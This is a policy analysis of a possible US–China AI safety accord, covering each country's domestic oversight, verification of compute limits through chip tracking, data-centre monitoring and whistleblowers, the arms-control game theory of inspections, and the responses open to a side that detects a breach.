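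The US government has skilled people, but they have little power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. The largest group of American testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological dangers.

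Washington has a great deal of leverage over AI companies. While the framework was still in preparation, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to selected organisations for two weeks at the government's request. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government has no statutory power to make them hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry in the national interest. An administration that wants to stop a company from breaching the agreement can therefore usually find a way, but no law requires it to act against a breach it would rather tolerate.

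Trump's main answer to the mishaps of 2026 was a pledge by the companies. On 29 September six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (China has no part in it, and "super intelligence" here means AI of every kind.) Each company promises four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use;
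- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

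The pledge had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to have an internal team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of January it will be clear whether the companies keep simple promises about staffing and paperwork, but much less clear whether the controls work, particularly since each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud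 services, are not among the six companies.

Some American states have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even if the state caught every violation, that fine would not deter a company that stood to gain more than $1 million, and frontier models cost billions to train. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy. Attorneys general and legislators of both parties have opposed similar proposals (Miller and Riddle, 2026, *Congress Must Create Workable National Framework*). If Congress adopted the framework without adding federal duties, Washington could have fewer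 binding rules to offer Beijing than it has now.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They could require testing, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. Lawmakers have already circulated a draft bill that includes independent audits and security tests. Trump would have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

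### What can Beijing do at home?

Chinese regulators already have much of the legal power that American ones lack. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that they have built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations in about four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online speech. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the CAC and pass a security assessment. Companies must also register certain recommendation algorithms and label AI-generated text, images and other content.

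The CAC designed these rules to protect existing controls on information, because its early concern was what AI might tell the public rather than superintelligence. MacCarthy thinks officials could easily adapt the system to dangerous capabilities. That seems right legally, since a regulator that can refuse a model for its political answers can also refuse it for its knowledge of pathogens. Testing would be harder to adapt, because checking for forbidden opinions takes a list of questions, while checking for help with biological weapons takes biologists, secure facilities and access to the model before release.

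China has people with some of these skills. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and the national cybersecurity standards committee has issued guidance on weapons misuse and loss of control. But Asia Society finds no Chinese body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier models, and little sign that Chinese testers work as closely with leading developers as CAISI's do. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own.

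In China, many agencies share the work of regulating AI. In August the industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). On 24 November the market regulator took credit for leading the development of dozens more (Xinhua, 2026, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). Two days later, according to Xinhua, the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI. The planning agency, the science ministry, the police and the state-security ministry also have roles. Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design", because the agencies check one another's authority. The commerce and foreign ministries, which talk to Washington, cannot give orders to the other agencies.

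A single AI law might resolve some of this. The planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up work on one, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. The lack of one matters less than it would in the United States, because Chinese ministries can impose binding rules without waiting for the legislature. A law would help most if it named one agency to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

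| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government check before release | Voluntary; focused on hacking ability | Compulsory for public services; focused mainly on content |
| Models that companies use only internally | Covered by the companies' pledge, not by law | Outside the main rules on generative AI |
| Technical testers | CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear laboratories | Several institutes, none with clear authority |
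| National law on frontier models | None; a draft bill exists | None; the government has promised an AI law |

The gap in the second row is serious because a company could use a powerful model to speed up its own AI research for months without releasing it to anyone. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, and the American review begins only when a developer prepares to release a model. If breakout time turns out to be short, this kind of internal use is one of the most likely reasons.

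### Who polices the government?

None of these rules gives an outsider power over the armed forces. Three days after his order on voluntary review, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It lets agencies develop their own AI where commercial products do not suit them, and puts further guidance in a classified annex. The memorandum requires testing and obedience to American law, but it leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for their own organisations' compliance.

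Trump also removed a possible check by AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that, under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends. They must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy. There is a good military reason for the first rule, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But a company that discovered its model was being used in a forbidden project would have no technical means to stop it, and could lose its contracts if it kept objecting.

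The agencies that watch the companies are also among their most eager customers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the companies' pledge, and the memorandum also requires his office to help bring the newest models into intelligence work. The NSA, whose director decides which models need review, both carries out cyberattacks and defends against them. A dangerous new ability could give an official in either job a reason to restrict a model or to buy it.

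China's People's Liberation Army has its own channel for acquiring AI. Since 2018, its science and technology commission has run local groups that look for commercial breakthroughs and pass them to military users, with visible activity in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, according to Asia Society. China's civilian regulators have no authority over this work.

American institutions offer more of a check than Chinese ones. Congress can question generals and cut their budgets, and courts can hear some complaints against the government. But they would enforce an accord with China only if it became part of American law. Much of the evidence would also be secret.

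Military contracts also make private breaches harder to distinguish from state-ordered ones. An outsider who finds a forbidden model in a company's data centre may be unable to tell whether the company was acting on its own initiative or working for the army. Each government already suspects that the other's companies serve the state. Asia Society reports that cooperation between Washington and the leading American laboratories reinforces Beijing's belief that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. The title of a Chinese analysis of Trump's June memorandum, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), reflects that belief. American officials have similar suspicions about Chinese companies and the People's Liberation Army.

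### The case for self-policing

The main practical advantage of self-policing is that it needs no foreign inspectors. Neither government wants the other's experts inside its best laboratories, where they could learn how to build a model as well as test one. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model's safety properly without access to it, and Asia Society notes that in Washington this can easily sound like a request for American technology. Domestic officials also know the companies, speak the language and can make arrests.

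Each government also has its own reasons to restrain its companies. Sheehan expects the most important decisions on AI safety to come from within the two countries, out of self-interest. Washington does not want an American model to help someone attack American banks, whatever Beijing does about its own models. The Chinese Communist Party has always been wary of technology it does not control.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the two sides worry about similar things. The paper compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It finds strong agreement that AI should be reliable and transparent to its users. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the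 most important American one, Biden's executive order on AI. Governments also will not always make sacrifices to prevent the risks they say they fear in official documents.

If each government would restrain its companies out of self-interest anyway, an accord that asks for no more than this is shallow in the sense that Downs and his colleagues describe. Self-policing is most reliable when the accord least changes what governments would have done without it.

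An accord could still help where a government is willing to act but worries about falling behind. Jones Walker reports that the Trump administration shortened the period for reviewing new models because critics thought it hurt competitiveness. If Bessent's estimate of the American lead is right, a review that delays a release by the full 30 days uses up between a sixth and a third of that lead. Americans would find this easier to accept if Chinese developers faced a similar delay, but they would want evidence that Chinese releases were actually being delayed.

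## What could each side check about the other?

Each side could check some things easily. If Chinese companies agreed to wait 30 days before releasing a new model, Americans would learn the release date from the news, and they could download an open-weight model and test it themselves. But they would not know when the company had finished training the model, or whether the army had used it in the meantime. To find out, they would need evidence from inside Chinese data centres or from the people who work there, and Beijing would need the same from the United States.

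Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions:

- Did the other side do the computing work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did its known data centres also do work that it did not declare?
- Does it have large data centres that nobody else knows about?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the question its rival is worst at answering, so good answers to three of them are little use if the fourth is a guess. Self-policing makes checking harder because American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and each government would then have to check the other's inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements but does not cover how the United States and China would do this.

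### The size of a training run

Most proposals focus on training, because training a frontier model takes so many chips. Suppose an accord covers every training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. (Proposed ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.) Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which is about 2.9 million chip-days.

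| Chips | Time for the run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the servers and the network. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar total of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, of which the chips themselves use about 70.

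A site that draws 140 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A government could cheat by training on fewer chips for longer, but a frontier model that takes eight years to train will be obsolete long before it is finished. Splitting the training run between many small sites is a more serious worry. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency. If they do, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

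### The methods compared

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle answer all four questions. Satellite images are only a supplement, because they cannot show what a data centre is computing.

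The table compares the main methods. Its estimates of readiness come mostly from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it shows | Cooperation needed | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | None | Small sites; the work being done | In use |
| Electricity data | Large, steady demand for power | Utility records, unless spies get them | Small sites; the work being done | Usable now |
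| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chip makers and their governments | Old stocks; smuggled chips | Partly available |
| Data-centre inspections | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Entry to the site | The work being done | Could start at once |
| Reporting by chips | Location, software and work | Chips that both sides trust | Older chips; tampering | One version in under two years, most others later |
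| Network monitoring | Data going in and out, or between chips | Devices on the cables, and guards | Work whose results stay inside | Months for a demonstration, years for full use |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really took place | Saved records and a trusted computing site | Undeclared work | Years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any breach | Access to staff, and protection for them | Secrets that loyal or frightened staff keep | Could start at once |

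Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three checks each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, and their failures were unrelated, a breach would escape all three one time in eight. But the failures may well be related. A government that keeps foreigners out of a site blocks every device they would have installed there, and one that intimidates its scientists weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

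### Looking for data centres from outside

Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. This conclusion rests on a single test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer's classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this classifier.

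Electricity records also help identify data centres. Unlike most businesses, a data centre draws nearly the same power at midnight as at noon. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so the records only show which sites might be data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that electricity records also give a rough idea of how much computing takes place at a known site.

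These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that is trying to hide could have secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed. They found that satellites would probably not detect the heat but could well detect the ships and shipyards needed to build and service the site. They think a secret site on land is more likely.

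### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a factory and follow each one to a registered data centre. Records of customs declarations and large payments would help inspectors find chips that went elsewhere.

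Records of who owns the world's advanced AI chips are already fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more research to identify most of the rest and leave about a million chips unexplained.

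A million chips could still finish the training run in the example in three days if they were all as fast as the H100 and worked together. Most of them are probably scattered among small, innocent owners, but with so many chips, an accord would need a thorough count at the start. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for the biggest centres.

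The two governments would start with unequal access to information about each other. Washington can get sales records from Nvidia and ask Taiwan and the Netherlands for more. As Chinese companies replace foreign chips with their own, those records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and Washington will depend on Chinese factory records or on spies. Beijing can learn a good deal about American data centres from building permits, company reports and newspapers, but company accounts do not show how many chips the US government uses in secret.

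### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could start by counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

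Each side could get information about the other's chips from the chips themselves. Many modern chips have *secure boot*, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from several known places, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive. Anyone who extracted the key could fake all of this, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Trust is also a political problem, because the manufacturer usually decides which software its chips accept. Beijing would have to trust Nvidia, and Washington would have to trust Huawei.

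Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side build its own security processor and that every device contain both. If the two processors disagreed, the device would lock. Adding the second processor might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. Inspectors would also closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95%. These inspections would protect well against a large secret training run, which needs many thousands of chips, but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model out of the system.

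Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They assumed strong political support, which neither government has offered.

Network monitoring has made some of the clearest progress in 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

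1. The device removes details from each message in which the operator could hide extra information, such as its exact timing.
2. It computes a *hash* of the message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message but does not reveal what the message says.
3. The foreign verifier keeps the hashes, and the data centre keeps the messages.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The data centre must send the matching messages to a sealed facility, which checks them against the declared work without showing them to the verifier.

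The operator can monitor the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves on it. The two sides don't need to trust the same processor, which would be hard to arrange. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The device covers only part of the problem. Guards or cameras must make sure the building has no other connections, and a forbidden run could still take place if its results stayed inside. The authors are therefore also working on a way to monitor the links between the chips.

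The sealed facility in the last step would re-run samples of the declared work. For a training run, it would start from a saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the same data and code, and compare the results. The sample can be small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If 1% are false, 320 checks give the same chance.

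The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier must either accept small differences or remove their cause. Both governments must also trust the facility with some of the most valuable data in the world. Harack and colleagues propose building a dedicated data centre that each side can examine in detail.

Re-running confirms only the work a company declares. To find undeclared work, a verifier could use power meters to estimate the chips' total computing and subtract what the company declared. But if the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips is accurate only to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Over a year, that adds up to 1.8 million chip-days, or nearly two-thirds of the training run in the example.

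Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers to customers, but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not see any code. This approach suits an agreement that limits training but not the use of existing models.

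### What people could reveal

A secret training run with 100,000 chips would need many technicians to keep repairing its machines, and any of them might reveal it. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the larger run would stop about 47 times a day.

Governments could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He suggests that an AI programme could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Neither government is likely to welcome this. Chinese officials, for example, might well call a Chinese engineer who reported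 a secret laboratory a spy, even though American officials would consider the engineer a whistleblower.

Inspectors could interview researchers separately and look for contradictions between their accounts. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, so inspectors would know whom to ask. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to be conclusive, but a suspicious result could prompt a closer look.

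Both methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because projects will need fewer people, and a project with fifty people is easier to keep secret than one with five thousand.

### How long would preparation take?

Harack and colleagues ask what two governments could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, their answer is "no" now and "yes" after five years. For a system to detect AI emergencies, it changes from "no" to "maybe". For rules on AI weapons, it changes only from "very limited" to "limited".

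These are informed judgments about things nobody has built at full scale. Work in 2026 has made the designs more detailed, but Washington and Beijing have not announced any joint test of them. Five years is also long compared with the lead the accord would try to keep stable, which Bessent put at three to six months. To have checks on computing ready for an accord in 2031, the governments would have to start funding them now, before they know what the accord will say. Much of this work is useful whatever the rules are, because almost any rule requires the verifier to know which models, data and code the other side used.

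### Why a fixed limit becomes harder to check

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose these improvements cut the amount needed by two-thirds every year, and a cheat still wants to finish training in 29 days.

| Year | Operations needed | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 47 megawatts |
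| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 5 megawatts |

The rate is only an illustration, but the effect is general. After three years, the run has become too small for satellites to detect reliably. It is also far below the accord's limit of 10²⁶, so it would not be a breach.

The governments could lower the limit each year, but then they would have to watch many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Tracking individual chips works better over time than looking for buildings, because registered chips stay under control even if a breach requires only a few. But chips left unregistered at the start become more dangerous every year, as fewer are needed for a breach.

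Baker and colleagues accept that no limit of this kind can last indefinitely. They think verification can cover the newest models for long enough to prepare defences before others can copy those models. That is a reasonable aim for an accord that both governments expect to revise, but it falls short of a permanent ban on models with a given level of ability.

### Running models, small experiments and military use

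Using a finished model is harder to detect than training one. A government could run a few copies on a small number of chips, and from outside this would look like any other small computing job. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, and admit that a model may be dangerous on a much smaller scale. Testing the other side's public products would not reveal what its army or spy agencies run in private. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters locked inside a few closely watched data centres, but that is impossible once a developer has published them.

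A limit on training also does little to restrict models that improve while running. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing power on each answer, without a new training run.

Small experiments are probably the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out around half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. That is one hundred-thousandth of the run in the example, and a single H100 could perform that many operations in 29 days. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory that wanted to catch up with the frontier would eventually need more chips.

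Military use combines several of these problems. AI in a drone or missile is small, moves around and depends on software its owner can change after an inspector leaves. As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding would require an officer to really consider a target before approving it, but no satellite can show whether that happened. A military could show an inspector its written procedures, but it would be much less willing to hand over records of an actual operation.

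### When inspection gives too much away

Whoever checks a data centre may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of risk is the main reason rival states so seldom limit their weapons. A deal has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that one side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. If catching cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by stopping the arms race.

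In their model, one state watches and the other may try to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and has a chance *p* of succeeding in each period. If it fails, the watching state detects it with chance *t*. *S* is the total benefit that the deal brings the two sides, *G* is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheat compared with what it would get after being punished, and *d* is the weight of the next period's payoff, as before. When the watching state relies on its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold if

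d × [p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k.

The left side is the benefit a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d = 0.99, S = 20, G = 50 and k = 0.5. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs only a 14% chance of detecting a failed one. If the chance of success rises to 30%, it needs a 61% chance of detection. So if AI research speeds up and a secret project can succeed sooner, each side will want to monitor the other much more closely.

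Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however much a state wanted the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would notice a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This argument is less convincing for AI. A country that had kept its promise for two years might have dispersed its researchers and let its data centres fall behind, which would leave it worse off than if it had never signed, even if it noticed the breach at once.

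Their account of Iraq shows that the problem can lead to war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders believed that the United States would use the information to overthrow them. The United States, unable to confirm that the programmes had ended, invaded in 2003. By contrast, the great powers limited large warships between the world wars, because spies could count the ships without the other side's permission.

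Large data centres are few and easy to see, which helps, but the same building may train a commercial model in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that having both civilian and military uses does not by itself make a technology hard to control. It causes trouble by limiting what the parties to an agreement can learn about the technology. Daley gives two examples from their work. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian life, whereas a fermentation tank may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A data centre is as easy to see as the silo, but its use is as hard to identify as the tank's.

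Each government could also honestly believe that equal inspections favoured the other, because the two have different things to lose. China publishes less about its economy and armed forces, so inspectors would learn more there that isn't already public. American companies have the more advanced models, so a leak about how they train them would help China more than a leak from Chinese companies would help the United States.

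### Can checks protect secrets?

Privacy-preserving methods are designed to reveal only whether a state is complying. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several of them by what the user has to trust. Protected areas inside a chip are fast, but the user must trust whoever made the chip. Having several providers repeat the work is safe if at least one of them is honest. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its data, requires no trust in the hardware but still takes a lot of computation to produce.

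If an American company trained a commercial model in a declared data centre with Cankaya and colleagues' device on its cables, Beijing would receive hashes and, from the sealed facility, a "pass" or "fail" for each sample. It would not get the model, the code or the customers' messages. A pass or fail carries too little information to reveal anything valuable. For declared commercial work, these methods could therefore remove much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used protected chips for confidential safety tests, though in a pilot with two willing partners, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, rather than against a hostile state.

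Some information would still leak. Daley points out that a series of harmless reports can show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when an intelligence agency combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. Better AI makes it easier both to guess such details and to detect cheating. But a government that fears the guesses may share less, and its rival will then ask for more. Daley concludes that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

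The governments could limit what the checks reveal by fixing in advance how many answers the verifier gets each month, and by delaying or rounding off figures such as the number of chips in use. The checks would then be less precise, and the governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. A government that opposed the agreement could always say the remaining uncertainty was too great.

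Privacy-preserving methods are much less useful for detecting hidden sites. Even a perfect proof that one data centre obeyed the rules is no evidence about another that nobody declared. To look for undeclared sites, governments still need satellites, chip records, informants and sometimes visits to suspicious buildings, where inspectors would also see whatever else is inside.

They also do little for military sites. Each military would have to let a device that the other side helped to design into its secret computing centres, and would worry that the device was spying, even if its specification ruled that out. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If both militaries did all their large training runs in separate, declared buildings, inspectors could check those runs without entering a base. The finished models would then go to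 the bases, where inspectors could not monitor them.

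## What could one side do if it caught the other cheating?

Suppose an agreement limits the size of training runs, and American analysts conclude that a Chinese company is exceeding the limit in an undeclared data centre. No court can order the company to stop, so the US government has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and how to respond. The Chinese government would face the same decisions if it caught an American company.

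The injured side also has to act in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which evidence of a breach helps only if it arrives within a "response window", because a late breakout can't be reversed. If evidence arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Suppose a breach takes six months to produce a lasting advantage, and monitors need two months on average to find it (m = 0.5). If a response takes two months to work, monitors have four months to find the breach and an 86% chance of doing so. If the response takes five months, they have one month and a 39% chance.

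| Response | Would a government do it? | When would it take effect? | Proportionate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Yes | Days | Yes | Can end a private breach; seldom an ordered one |
| Publishing the evidence | Usually, unless it exposes spies | Days or weeks | Yes | Pressure, but also public denials |
| Suspending the matching obligation | Yes, if it can use the freedom | Months | Usually | Can restore compliance |
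| Trade and technology penalties | Yes; both have used them | Months | Depends on the size | A bargain or a trade war |
| Withdrawal | Only if it can face a race | Months | Only for a serious breach | Ends the accord |
| Destroying assets placed within reach | Doubtful | Minutes to days | Only for an extreme breach | Probably ends the accord |
| Sabotage or force | Covert sabotage, perhaps; open attack, rarely | Hours to weeks | Only for an extreme breach | Delay, and a risk of war |

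### Protest and publicity

A private protest is a sensible first step, because the other government may not know what its company is doing and can stop it without losing face. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set deadlines for such complaints in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. But if the accused government ordered the breach, even five days is enough to move chips and wipe records.

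Publishing the evidence puts more pressure on the accused government and warns other countries. But it can also reveal how the evidence was obtained, and the public may not believe the evidence. The United States showed the UN Security Council convincing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, but the evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes it presented there in February 2003 turned out to be wrong. Results from monitoring devices that both sides helped design would be easier to publish and harder to dismiss. But a government that has publicly denied a breach may find it harder to end it quietly.

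### Suspending one's own obligations

If one side commits a *material breach* of a two-party treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows the other to suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it. A breach is material if the party repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run far above the agreed limit would qualify, but a report filed two days late would not.

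The Convention also requires a state to give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, to wait at least three months for objections. That is half of a six-month breakout time, so the two governments should write a shorter period into the accord. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law. China joined in 1997 but opted out of the article that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice or to conciliation.

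The law of *countermeasures* gives the injured state more options. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the breach ends, and it may not involve force. If the state is mistaken about the breach, its countermeasure is itself illegal. Under these rules, Washington could answer a breach of an AI treaty by suspending a promise in a trade treaty, which Article 60 would not permit.

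The current US–China understandings on AI do not bind either government, so neither would need a legal ground to abandon them.

Suspending the agreement works best when it limits AI development itself. If China exceeded a cap on training runs, the United States could start larger runs too, and China would lose the American restraint it signed the accord to get. Aarne and Petrie argue that a deal is more stable if each side can abandon it at once, because a cheater then has little time to build a lead. But the injured side needs chips and researchers ready to do this, and keeping them ready also shortens the time it would need to gain a lead by cheating, which gives its rival a new reason to worry.

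Responding in kind makes little sense for safeguards against shared dangers. If a Chinese company released a model without checking whether it could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the United States would gain nothing by releasing an untested model of its own, so it would need to impose a penalty in some other area.

### Chips and rare earths

Either side could punish cheating by cutting off exports the other needs. The United States and its partners control the supply of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. China dominates the production of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and other products. Threats to cut off these supplies are credible because both governments have done it before. When Beijing restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within two months.

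These penalties do harm, but mostly not to the AI project that broke the agreement. A ban on new chips doesn't affect the chips already running in a secret data centre, so it would slow the next forbidden model rather than the current one. A shortage of magnets affects car factories long before it affects an AI laboratory.

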